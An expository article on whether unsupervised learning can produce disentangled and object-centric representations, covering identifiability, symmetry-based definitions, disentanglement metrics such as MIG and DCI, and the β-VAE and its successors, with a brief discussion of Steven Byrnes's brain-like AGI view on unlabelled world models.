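# Whether Unsupervised Learning Can Yield Disentangled and Object-Centric Representations

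## The question and the ideas needed to understand it

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw data, such as images or video, into a form that later computations can use more easily, usually a much shorter list of numbers. In unsupervised representation learning, nobody tells the learner what the numbers should stand for, so they may not stand for anything a person would recognise. Researchers have hoped for two kinds of structure in the list. In a disentangled representation, each number represents a single property of the scene, such as a colour or a position. In an object-centric representation, each group of numbers describes one object.

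### A scene stored as ten numbers

Suppose engineers train a system on short videos of two balls drifting over a black background. Each ball keeps its colour throughout a video, but the colours differ from one video to the next. Each frame has 64 by 64 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 12,288 numbers. The system has to reduce two consecutive frames to ten numbers and predict the next frame from those ten alone. Ten is just enough, since each ball has a hue, two coordinates of position and two of velocity. After training, the system predicts well. Does any one of the ten numbers represent a ball's colour? Does any of them describe only the left-hand ball?

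The ten numbers are the system's representation of the scene, the vector it computes from an input and uses in place of that input. The hue of the left-hand ball is a factor of variation, a property that can change while the others stay fixed. Researchers use the term latent variable in two senses and switch freely between them. It can mean an unobserved quantity assumed to have generated the data, such as the true position of a ball, which no single pixel records. It can also mean a learned coordinate that is supposed to represent such a quantity. Much of the subject concerns whether the learned coordinates match the quantities that generated the data.

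Three functions connect the true latent variables, the frames and the ten numbers. The generator turns the latent variables into an observation. Here it is the program that drew the balls, and for a real camera it would be the physics of light and lenses. The encoder turns frames into the ten numbers. The decoder turns the ten numbers back into a picture, so it is a learned stand-in for the generator. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) writes the encoder as $f$ and the decoder as $g$, so training reduces the difference between an input $x$ and its reconstruction $g(f(x))$. The ball system differs only in its target, which is the next frame instead of the same one. The usual reason for the narrow middle, given in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with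 the world* (2018), is that a code much shorter than the input forces the encoder to compress, and compression often brings out the main factors of variation.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran a real experiment close to this imaginary one in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*. They filmed nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame, and trained an encoder and decoder to predict the next pair of frames from the current pair. Each frame holds 49,152 values, but an angle and an angular velocity completely describe the state of a single pendulum. One frame would be insufficient input at any resolution because it shows the arm's position but not its speed.

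The team trained a wider network and estimated the number of variables from the geometry of its codes. Narrowing the channel until prediction failed did not work, because predictions broke down when they cut the code straight to the true number. If the codes lie on a surface of dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ of any code grows in proportion to $r^d$, so the growth rate gives $d$. A second encoder and decoder then compressed the codes to that many numbers. A double pendulum has four state variables, and the estimate was 4.7 according to Columbia Engineering. Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, thought that was close enough.

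Knowing how many variables a system has does not tell us which ones they are. Chen and colleagues point out that a system's state variables are not unique, and that the pendulum could be described by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its angle and speed. (Strictly, the two energies leave out which side the arm is on and which way it is swinging.) A later study in the same line, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), plotted the variables that such a network finds for four systems when it is constrained only by prediction, and described the resulting state space as "highly disorganized". Added constraints gave smoother trajectories. Smooth variables are easier to work with mathematically, but they may still not be ones that physicists have a name for.

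### Why good prediction leaves the variables open

Suppose one system stores the hue $h$ and horizontal position $p$ of the left-hand ball in the ball video, and another stores $a = h + p$ and $b = h - p$. The second system's decoder can compute $h = (a+b)/2$ and $p = (a-b)/2$ before it draws anything, so the two systems produce identical frames and make identical errors on every video. But in the second system, moving the ball sideways changes both stored numbers, and so does changing its hue. This representation is entangled, meaning that changing one factor changes several coordinates, while the first system's is disentangled.

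Nothing depends on sums and differences. As *Independently Controllable Factors* observes, any one-to-one transformation $T$ of the code will do. Replace the encoder $f$ by $T \circ f$ and the decoder $g$ by $g \circ T^{-1}$, and the transformation cancels in the middle:

$$g \circ T^{-1} \circ T \circ f = g \circ f.$$

The reconstruction error does not change, so low error is no reason to expect separated factors. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014) had already explained in words that an autoencoder that can reconstruct its input must keep every factor somewhere in the code, but that the factors end up mixed across the latent variables unless something separates them.

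The cancellation assumes that the networks are flexible enough to absorb $T$ and that training does not favour either version. In practice, a network's architecture and training procedure may favour one. Such a preference comes from an inductive bias, which is any assumption, in the architecture, the objective or the choice of data, that makes a learner prefer one solution among those that fit equally well. A convolutional network, for example, favours patterns among neighbouring pixels and treats them alike wherever they occur in the image. For the balls, a penalty on the number of coordinates that change from frame to frame would favour $h$ and $p$ over $a$ and $b$, because the hue stays constant within a video while the position drifts.

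*Recent Advances in Autoencoder-Based Representation Learning* (2018) lists several such general assumptions, including that data fall into clusters, that nearby moments resemble each other, and that independent factors generate the data. A 2019 theorem shows that the last assumption alone is not enough to rule out remixing.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with the right answer. A person could record the hue and position of every ball, and engineers could directly train the first coordinate to equal the hue. Unsupervised learning has only the observations. Predicting the next frame of a video counts as unsupervised in this sense because the right answers come from the video itself and no one has labeled the factors or the objects. Chen and colleagues call their training self-supervised, though, and some writers treat prediction as a kind of supervised learning.

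### The unlabelled world model

Labelling two balls is easy, so the question matters mainly for systems whose internal variables cover everything they have learned. A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to the learner's own actions. The ball predictor would become a small world model if it could also push the balls. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that every large AI laboratory wanted world models, and listed better interpretability as a possible benefit. It also described a dispute over how to build them. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself inside a network with enough varied training data, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought an entirely new architecture was necessary.

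Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, approaches the problem through neuroscience. He studies "brain-like AGI", which *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) explains as an artificial general intelligence that uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. His central neuroscientific claim, made in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), is that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, roughly the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch", while the hypothalamus and brainstem do not. A part of the brain learns from scratch if its early outputs help the organism no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the individual's lifetime. A neural network that starts from random weights fits this definition,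 as does a blank flash drive.

On Byrnes's account, the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as learning rates, so the cortex is not a blank slate. These can be complex, and even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of cortex would be consistent with his account. The genome does not supply the content, most of which, he argues in *The short-term predictor* (revised January 2026), comes from prediction. Every fraction of a second the cortex predicts the incoming sights, sounds and touches and corrects its model where it was wrong, which is why a person opening a cupboard notices at once that somebody has oiled the hinge. CompCogNeuro's textbook chapter *Predictive learning* similarly describes infants who cannot yet move about learning a great deal by watching.

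Byrnes supports the claim with reviews finding that the cortex contributes little to what newborns do, and with the broad similarity of tissue across the cortex. He also points to cells in the cerebellum and elsewhere that seem to combine their inputs at random, so that anything downstream would have to learn what the combinations mean. But he says that most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept explaining things, which is hard for anyone else to check. He counts many computational neuroscientists as likely allies. He lists as opponents evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and everyone who thinks that evolution has "pretrained" the cortex.

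A commenter under the post cited evidence for pretraining. Animals that have never seen anything, because experimenters kept their eyelids shut, already have cortical neurons tuned to edges of a particular orientation. The post partly allows for this, since waves of spontaneous activity in the retina before birth might serve as training data. The commenter also noted that engineers invented convolutional networks because networks without built-in assumptions learned images poorly. Byrnes agreed but said this did not contradict his view, because a convolutional network has a strong inductive bias but still learns from scratch, starting from random weights.

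This dispute has only a limited bearing on whether the learned variables are readable. Replying to another reader under *The short-term predictor*, Byrnes allowed that evolution might have set a few connections in advance, though he doubted it, and said that his main conclusions would still hold. Nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning, and the genome still could not rely on any particular neuron to carry any particular meaning. The dispute does affect how orderly the learned variables are likely to be. If evolution gave the cortex strong biases towards, say, edges or whole objects, the cortex's world model may be tidier than one that a machine with weaker biases would build.

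A machine built on the same lines would hold what Byrnes calls "a mountain of unlabeled information", from the usual colour of tyres to tricks for a type of mathematical problem that nobody could describe. This makes it hard to give the machine a goal. Its programmers might want it to try to cure Alzheimer's disease, but they could not simply write code that refers to that concept, because it would sit at some unknown place in the learned structure, if it were there at all. The same difficulty arose in evolution with the concept of having many descendants.

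For example, an engineer who wants to reward the ball system whenever the left-hand ball is red has to find that ball's hue among the ten numbers. If the representation is entangled, no single number holds the hue. The engineer could still work out the right combination by experiment, which is roughly what interpretability researchers do with trained networks. Byrnes supports that work but warns against relying on it, because a world model might have millions of entries that each take careful study, and it would keep changing while people studied it.

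### One coordinate per factor, one vector per object

The older way to organise the list is to give each factor of variation its own coordinate. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) made this an explicit aim and distinguished it from invariance, which means building features that ignore whatever is irrelevant to the task. A system that only has to name the colour of a ball can discard its position. But a learner often does not know which tasks will come later, so the review concluded that the most robust approach is to disentangle as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical. In the ball example, a disentangled code would work like a panel of ten dials, where turning one changes only the hue of one ball.

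The other proposal gives each object its own vector, so the ten numbers become one vector of five for each ball. Researchers call these vectors slots. Slots are interchangeable, meaning that they share one format and either can hold either ball. In the panel of dials, a dial for "hue of the left-hand ball" jumps from red to blue when the balls drift past each other, although neither ball has changed colour. A slot can stay with its ball throughout, and a third ball needs only a third slot. Slot attention, the best-known method of this kind, learns without labels to divide a scene among slots. Slots do not by themselves separate properties, however, because a slot could still encode hue and position as $a$ and $b$.

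### Three separate questions

Whether unsupervised learning can produce such representations is several separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Whether any learner could recover the true variables, given unlimited data and perfect training, is a mathematical question. The answer depends on whether the model class is identifiable, meaning that all models in the class that fit the data perfectly agree on the latent variables, up to harmless changes such as reordering. The example of remixed hue and position shows that a class with no restrictions is not identifiable. Every proof of identifiability therefore relies on some restriction, and it applies to real video only to the extent that real video satisfies that restriction.

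Only experiments can tell whether existing methods recover the true factors, and the results need not follow the theory. A method can fail despite a theoretical guarantee, because its data are finite and its training imperfect, or succeed without one if an unnoticed bias in the training happens to favour the separated version. Checking requires knowing the true factors, which is easy when a program drew the balls and hard otherwise. Chen and colleagues could verify their count of variables only for the systems whose physics was already known. For the others, such as the flame, they could say only that the ranking looked reasonable.

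A variable the learner has recovered is readable if a person can name its value and interpret it correctly. A variable can be perfectly separated from the others without being readable. For example, a coordinate that tracked only a pendulum's kinetic energy would mean something to a physicist but very little to most other people. Some of what a capable system learns may have no short description in anyone's vocabulary. Byrnes gives the example of the thousands of unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. The number of variables also matters. A person could turn each of the ten dials and watch the balls in an afternoon, but this method would not work for a world model with millions of dials.

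## What "disentangled" means and how it is measured

Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of disentanglement. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes the intuition most of them share, that a change in one underlying factor should change one coordinate of the representation.

Disentanglement combines two demands. Each coordinate of the code should respond to only one factor (modularity), and each factor should be encoded in only one coordinate (compactness). Some researchers add a third demand, explicitness, which means that a linear formula can recover every factor from the code. Nearly everyone accepts modularity, but researchers disagree about the other two, which explains much of the disagreement between the scores described below.

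### A definition based on symmetry

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, start from the ways a scene can change instead of from a list of factors. Their example is a grid world with one object, which can step left, right, up or down, or around a circle of hues. If it steps off one edge, it reappears at the opposite edge. These changes count as symmetries because the object remains the same object. Together they form a group, a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. This group splits into three subgroups, for horizontal moves, vertical moves and changes of colour.

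Let $f$ be the map from the state of the world $w$ to its representation. The definition first requires that every transformation $g$ of the world has a counterpart acting on the representation, so that

$$f(g \cdot w) = g \cdot f(w).$$

Moving the object and then encoding the picture must give the same result as encoding first and then applying the counterpart of the move. The representation must also divide into parts, one for each subgroup, so that each subgroup changes its own part and leaves the rest alone. With two subgroups, this means

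$$(g_1, g_2) \cdot (v_1, v_2) = (g_1 \cdot v_1,\; g_2 \cdot v_2).$$

In the grid world this agrees fairly well with the intuitive definition. Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on pictures of such a world. A VAE is an autoencoder with a noisy code and a training penalty on the information in that code. Their VAE learned one coordinate each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour, but it lost the wrap-around, so positions that are neighbours across the edge were encoded at opposite ends of a coordinate.

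The two definitions disagree about rotation in three dimensions. A program can set an object's orientation using three independently chosen angles, and a code that stored each angle in its own coordinate would satisfy the intuitive definition. It would fail the symmetry definition because the result of two rotations can depend on their order. Suppose an arrow points straight up. A quarter turn about the $x$ axis lays it along the $y$ axis, and a quarter turn about $y$ then leaves it there. If the turns happen in the opposite order, the arrow ends up along $x$. If each rotation changed only its own part of the representation, the order would not matter. A representation that satisfies the symmetry definition therefore has to keep all rotations together in one part with several dimensions, although it can still separate rotation from colour.

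The symmetry definition is also more permissive in that a part may have several coordinates, and its axes may point in any direction. Higgins and colleagues give a code for the grid world that places each property on a circle, so that a position $x$ among $N$ columns becomes the pair $\cos(2\pi x/N)$, $\sin(2\pi x/N)$. This code keeps the wrap-around, and every move acts on it as a rotation. It also breaks the rule of one coordinate per factor by using two.

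The definition requires somebody to choose how to split the group. Suppose a code stores position $p$ and the difference $h - p$ between hue and position, counted around the circle. Consider one subgroup that shifts position and hue together by the same number of steps, and another that shifts only the hue. The first changes only $p$ and the second changes only $h - p$, so the code is disentangled with respect to that split. Higgins and colleagues call such mixed splits possible but unnatural, and leave the problem of finding the natural one to future work. They believe that a learner could discover useful splits by acting on the world, and they suggest a search procedure as an alternative. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, went further and argued that static observations alone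 are not enough to learn such representations.

### Separate factors need not be independent

Many methods look for coordinates that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others. Independence depends on how often different scenes appear in the data, whereas disentanglement concerns how the code responds when a factor changes, and a code can have one property without the other.

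Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use the example of a ball on a field. Two numbers fix its position, either the Cartesian coordinates $(x, y)$ or the polar coordinates $(r, \theta)$, which are the distance and direction from the centre. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on a square field, $x$ and $y$ are independent. Distance and direction are not, because the ball can only be very far from the centre if it lies towards a corner. On a round field of radius $R$ the situation reverses. A ball near the far right edge must have $y$ close to zero, so $x$ and $y$ are dependent, while the density in polar coordinates splits into two separate factors:

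$$\frac{r}{\pi R^2} = \frac{2r}{R^2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}.$$

A learner that requires independent factors would therefore describe the same ball differently on a square field and a round one. Simon and colleagues prefer to test whether every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others. This test also selects $(x, y)$ on the square field, even if the positions aren't uniform. But on the round field it would seem to favour polar coordinates, as independence does.

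Factors can also be distinct but correlated. Simon and colleagues mention hair length and gender, which nobody would confuse but which go together in most collections of photographs. Altitude and temperature are another of their examples, since mountains are cold but a heated hut can stand on one. Here a demand for independence can actively favour an entangled code. Let $u$ and $v$ be altitude and temperature, each rescaled to have variance 1, and suppose that they follow a joint bell curve with any correlation short of perfect. Then

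$$\operatorname{Cov}(u+v,\; u-v) = \operatorname{Var}(u) - \operatorname{Var}(v) = 0,$$

so the sum and the difference are independent although $u$ and $v$ are not. A learner that preferred independent coordinates would choose the mixture over the two quantities that have names.

*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes disentangling correlated factors as finding a model whose latent variables can each be varied independently, even when the factors are sampled unevenly in the data. Its experiments used artificial faces rotated in two directions, with the rotations sampled in four ways. One was uniform and independent, and the other three were uneven, dependent or correlated. Training could produce a disentangled model under all four, but did so less often when the sampling was biased.

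### Identifiability, and two harmless ambiguities

Models in an identifiable class agree on the latent variables only up to harmless changes, so the definition depends on which changes count as harmless. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, write $g$ for the generator and $f$ for the encoder, so that $h = f \circ g$ takes the true latent variables $\mathbf{z}$ straight to the learned ones. Perfect recovery would make $h$ the identity. The strictest standard that researchers normally use allows

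$$h(\mathbf{z}) = P D \mathbf{z},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that multiplies each coordinate by its own non-zero number and $P$ is a permutation matrix that reorders them.

Reordering or rescaling the coordinates does not mix the factors. Observations cannot determine the order or the scale, because nothing in a picture of a ball shows that hue belongs in the first coordinate or that position should be in centimetres. Someone still has to work out which coordinate represents which factor.

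A looser standard, which Simon and colleagues adopt, also lets each coordinate be stretched unevenly, as on a logarithmic scale, provided the stretching is reversible. Each coordinate still corresponds to one factor. A third standard allows any invertible linear mixture of the factors, plus a constant. It is much weaker, because the sum and difference of hue and position would count as a successful recovery of both.

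### How the scores work

Experimenters measure how disentangled a trained system's code is by comparing it with the true factors. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) divides the scores into two kinds. Some require the experimenter to hold one factor fixed while the others vary. The rest need only labelled examples, from which the experimenter builds a table relating every factor to every coordinate of the code.

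The BetaVAE score is one of the metrics that require control over the factors of variation. The experimenter picks a factor, say hue, and draws pairs of images that share a hue and differ at random in everything else. The encoder turns each image into a code, and the absolute difference between the two codes is averaged over 64 pairs, coordinate by coordinate. If one coordinate encodes only hue, its average difference is zero. A linear classifier then predicts from these averages which factor was fixed, and its accuracy is the score.

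The classifier can be accurate even when the code is not disentangled. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) points out that it can reach 100% when only $K-1$ of $K$ factors have coordinates of their own, because if none of those coordinates shows a zero difference, the fixed factor must be the remaining one. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) constructs a code that scores 0.9967 even though each of its three coordinates copies one of two factors at random.

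The same 2018 paper proposed the FactorVAE score as a fix. The experimenter fixes one factor across a batch of images, divides each coordinate's variance by its usual variance, and finds the coordinate that varies least. Each batch gives one vote linking that coordinate to the fixed factor. The classifier assigns each coordinate to the factor it received the most votes for, and its accuracy is again the score. This fixes the flaw because each factor now needs a coordinate that varies little when that factor is fixed.

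But the winning coordinate only has to vary less than the others. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* also gives an example with three independent factors of equal variance and three coordinates, each a weighted sum of all three factors. One coordinate is $0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.5z_3$. Fixing $z_1$ leaves it with about 62% of its usual variance, while the other two keep about 76%, so it wins the vote. Each of the other factors also has its own winner, so the code scores a perfect 1 even though every coordinate mixes all three factors.

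The mutual information gap (MIG), from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, needs no classifier. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each factor $v_k$, the experimenter finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's entropy $H(v_k)$, which is the total number of bits needed to specify it:

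$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I_{\text{best}}(v_k) - I_{\text{second}}(v_k)}{H(v_k)}.$$

Suppose a factor takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. If the most informative coordinate carries 1.5 bits about the factor and the second most informative carries 0.5, the factor scores $(1.5 - 0.5)/2 = 0.5$. If the top two carry equal amounts, it scores 0, however much they carry. The subtraction lowers the score of mixed codes, in which several coordinates each hold some information about a factor. It also lowers the score of a code that stores a factor twice, which the paper defends by arguing that the second copy is unnecessary.

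DCI disentanglement measures whether each coordinate of the code helps to predict only one factor. The experimenter trains a model to predict each factor from the whole code and records how much each coordinate contributed. A coordinate that helps to predict only one factor scores 1, and one that helps equally with all of them scores 0. The final score is an average over the coordinates, weighted by how useful each one is. DCI completeness measures the reverse, whether the prediction of each factor depends on a single coordinate.

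SAP (separated attribute predictability) is similar to MIG but uses prediction instead of mutual information. The experimenter predicts each factor from one coordinate at a time, and the score is the gap in prediction quality between the best and second-best coordinates, averaged over factors. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) measures prediction quality by the share of variance explained for continuous factors and by classification accuracy for categorical ones.

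The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is common in work on identifiability. The experimenter computes the absolute correlation between every learned coordinate and every true factor, pairs coordinates with factors one to one to maximize the average, and reports that average. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) explains that the pairing step is there because the theory guarantees recovery only up to reordering.

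Two small codes show how much the choice of score matters. Let hue and position be independent, each with four equally likely values numbered 0 to 3. One code stores their sum and difference. The other stores each as a point on a circle, as in the grid world, which takes four coordinates in total. The scores below follow from the definitions, assuming unlimited data.

| Score | What the experimenter needs | Sum and difference | Circles |
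|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | control of the factors | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| FactorVAE | control of the factors | 0.5 (chance) | 1 |
| MIG | labelled examples | 0 | 0 |
| DCI disentanglement | labelled examples | 0 | 1 |
| SAP | labelled examples | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | labelled examples | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The circle code never mixes hue with position, but its cosine and sine each carry 1.5 of the 2 bits about their factor, so the gap between them is zero. The circle code also has a lower MCC than the mixture. Under the symmetry definition, three of the six results for the circle code would be errors. Real systems are rarely this extreme, but their scores do not always agree either.

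MCC can also overstate disentanglement when the factors are correlated. Suppose a code stores $2u + v$ and $u + 2v$, where the factors $u$ and $v$ are on the same scale. Its MCC is 0.89 if $u$ and $v$ are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the code mixes them equally in both cases. Joshi and colleagues prove more generally that the MCC of entangled linear codes approaches 1 as the correlation does. They also found that a code of pure noise scored 0.83 when it had half as many coordinates as there were examples, because some of the many random coordinates will correlate with the factors by chance. An MCC close to 1 is therefore weak evidence of disentanglement unless the researchers also report how correlated the factors were and what a random code would have scored.

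All six scores need the true factors, so none can be computed for the lava lamp or the flame that Chen and colleagues filmed. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) called for a reliable score that does not need them, since unsupervised disentangling is most useful when the factors are unknown. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) still reports DCI, FactorVAE and MIG.

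Even a complete set of labels depends on a choice of which variables to list. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with a temperature, a resistance, a current and a voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A learner that isn't given Ohm's law might reasonably use one coordinate for voltage. If the labels included only temperature and current, that coordinate would count as entangled, because voltage depends on both.

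## How the β-VAE and its relatives work

Unsupervised training cannot use the true factors, so a method needs some other reason to prefer a code that separates them. Until about 2018, methods usually favored statistically independent latent variables, most often by changing the penalty in a VAE. Several groups reported success, but a much larger comparison by Locatello and colleagues later called their evidence into question.

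### Factorial codes

The idea is older than the VAE. In 1989 Horace Barlow and his co-workers were looking for a code in binary digits that loses no information about the input and whose digits are independent of one another. Such a code is factorial, because the probability of a whole code word is the product of the probabilities of its digits. They proposed to find one by minimising the sum of the digits' separate entropies. If the code loses nothing, the data fix the entropy of the code as a whole, so the only thing left to reduce is the excess

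$$\text{TC}(z) = \sum_j H(z_j) - H(z).$$

This excess is called the total correlation, and it is zero only when the digits are independent. Two fair binary digits that always agree have 1 bit of entropy each but only 1 bit together, so their total correlation is 1 bit.

Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 1992 how a network might learn such a code. Each unit of the code has a predictor that learns to predict the unit's value from the other units, while the unit learns to be as hard to predict as possible. Early unsupervised methods of this kind did not scale well, as Higgins, Matthey and colleagues noted in *β-VAE* (2017).

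### What a coordinate costs

The encoder of a VAE produces two numbers for each coordinate, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The coordinate's value is then a random draw, $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The decoder receives the draws and assigns a probability to every possible value of every pixel. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

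Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian for the image $x$, and $p(x|z)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the actual image, so the first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The prior $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution, whose coordinates are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. The KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when they match. The expression is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image under the model, so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

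For Gaussians the second term is a sum over coordinates, and each one contributes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

A coordinate with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image is pure noise, and its KL penalty is zero. If the encoder instead gives an image $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + 0.01 - 1 + 4.61) = 2.31$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Halving $\sigma$ to 0.05 would add 0.69 nats, or about one bit.

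Reconstruction error is also measured in nats, so it can be compared directly with the KL penalty. Suppose that without this coordinate the decoder gives some white pixel only a 1% chance of being white. That pixel alone adds $\ln 100 = 4.61$ nats of reconstruction error, and a coordinate that fixed it would save more than its KL penalty. Training keeps a coordinate only if, on average over the images, it reduces reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds.

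The β-VAE changes one thing. It multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

At β = 4 the penalty for the same coordinate is 9.23 nats, and the coordinate would have to fix three such pixels instead of one to offset it. Higgins and colleagues derived this formula by seeking the best reconstruction subject to a limit on the KL term, and β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. They reasoned that a tight limit would force the network into an efficient code, and that if independent factors had generated the images, an efficient code with independent coordinates would separate those factors.

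The argument is incomplete because a standard normal distribution looks the same from every direction. The prior therefore does not favor putting horizontal position along one axis over spreading it across two. Higgins and colleagues conceded that alignment with the factors people have in mind was "not guaranteed", though they found it very common. Later work traced this alignment to the separate noise that the encoder adds to each coordinate.

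### The claim of 2017

Higgins and colleagues measured success with a test called the BetaVAE score. For this test, they generated 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a heart, an oval or a square at one of 32 horizontal positions, 32 vertical positions, 6 sizes and 40 rotations.

The β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, against 61.58% for the ordinary VAE. A semi-supervised network that had some knowledge of the factors reached 99.3%. Principal component analysis, a much older linear method, beat the ordinary VAE with 84.9%. The β-VAE's coordinates were also easy to recognise in latent traversals, in which the team varied one coordinate at a time and watched the output. One coordinate moved the shape sideways, one moved it up and down, one changed its size, and two behaved like the sine and cosine of its rotation.

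The headline score of 99.23% overstates the β-VAE's performance. Higgins and colleagues trained each model ten times, scored each copy three times, and discarded the worse half of the thirty scores, to exclude what they described as a few runs that had diverged. The BetaVAE score can also be perfect when one factor is missing. In *Disentangling by Factorising*, a β-VAE scored 100% on these images with three coordinates, none of which encoded rotation. When Higgins and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the shape from the β-VAE's code, it was right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

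No one had a list of the true factors for photographs or computer-drawn chairs, so the only evidence there was traversals. A single β-VAE learned separate coordinates for a chair's rotation, width and leg style, and it drew an armchair on a round office base, a combination absent from the data. On celebrity photographs, the ordinary VAE mixed head direction with emotion and gender, while the β-VAE separated them. But one coordinate that the team listed as a discovered factor ran from an elderly man to a younger woman, which most people would call two factors, age and gender.

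Raising β also blurs reconstructions. It removes information from the code, starting with details that change few pixels, because encoding them reduces reconstruction error the least. Disentanglement scores followed an inverted U as β increased: with β too low, the code had room to mix factors, and with β too high, it had too little capacity to hold them all separately. The training objective can't be used to tell where a model falls on this curve, since the sharpest reconstructions tended to come from entangled codes. Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing β using some labels or by inspecting latent traversals, and both methods require someone who knows roughly what the factors are.

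### Three parts of one penalty

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, the paper that also introduced the MIG score, asked which part of the KL term was doing the work. Let $q(z)$ be the distribution of codes over the whole data set, so that it pools the encoder's Gaussians for all images. Because the prior is a product over coordinates, multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ and by $\prod_j q(z_j)$ gives

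$$\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)} = \log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)} + \log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_j q(z_j)} + \sum_j \log\frac{q(z_j)}{p(z_j)}.$$

Averaging over images and codes turns the left side into the VAE's penalty and the right side into three quantities:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + \text{TC}(z) + \sum_j D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big).$$

The first is the mutual information between image and code, which the decoder uses to reconstruct the image. The second is Barlow's excess for continuous coordinates. For two Gaussian coordinates with correlation $\rho$, it equals $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.83 nats at a correlation of 0.9. The third keeps each coordinate's marginal distribution close to a standard normal.

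Averaged over the data, the KL term in a VAE's objective has three parts: the mutual information between the input and the code, the total correlation among the latent variables, and the divergence of each latent variable from its prior. The β-VAE multiplies all three by β, so a larger β encourages independent latent variables but also reduces the information they keep about the input. Its successors from 2017 and 2018 weight the parts differently.

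| Method | Mutual information | Total correlation | Coordinate-wise KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1, plus a penalty on covariances | 1, plus a penalty on variances |
| AnnealedVAE | ±γ | ±γ | ±γ |

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE have the same objective, with β = 1 + γ, but estimate the total correlation differently. Both use estimates because $q(z)$ is a mixture with one component for every training image, so computing it exactly would mean going through the whole data set at each step.

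*Disentangling by Factorising* introduces FactorVAE, which avoids the calculation by training a second network, called a discriminator. FactorVAE shuffles each coordinate separately across a batch of codes, which removes any dependence between coordinates but preserves each one's distribution. The discriminator learns to tell real codes from shuffled ones. If $D(z)$ is the probability it gives to a code being real, the average of $\log\frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over real codes estimates the total correlation. When the coordinates are independent, real and shuffled codes have the same distribution, so $D$ stays at one half and the estimate is zero. As in Schmidhuber's method, one network learns to detect dependence and another learns to remove it.

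On the same 2D shapes and at about the same reconstruction error, FactorVAE had an average FactorVAE score of around 0.82 over ten random seeds, compared with around 0.73 for the β-VAE. Neither model reliably captured shape. The discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, although the true value still fell during training. A low total correlation does not guarantee disentanglement, since a code that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero.

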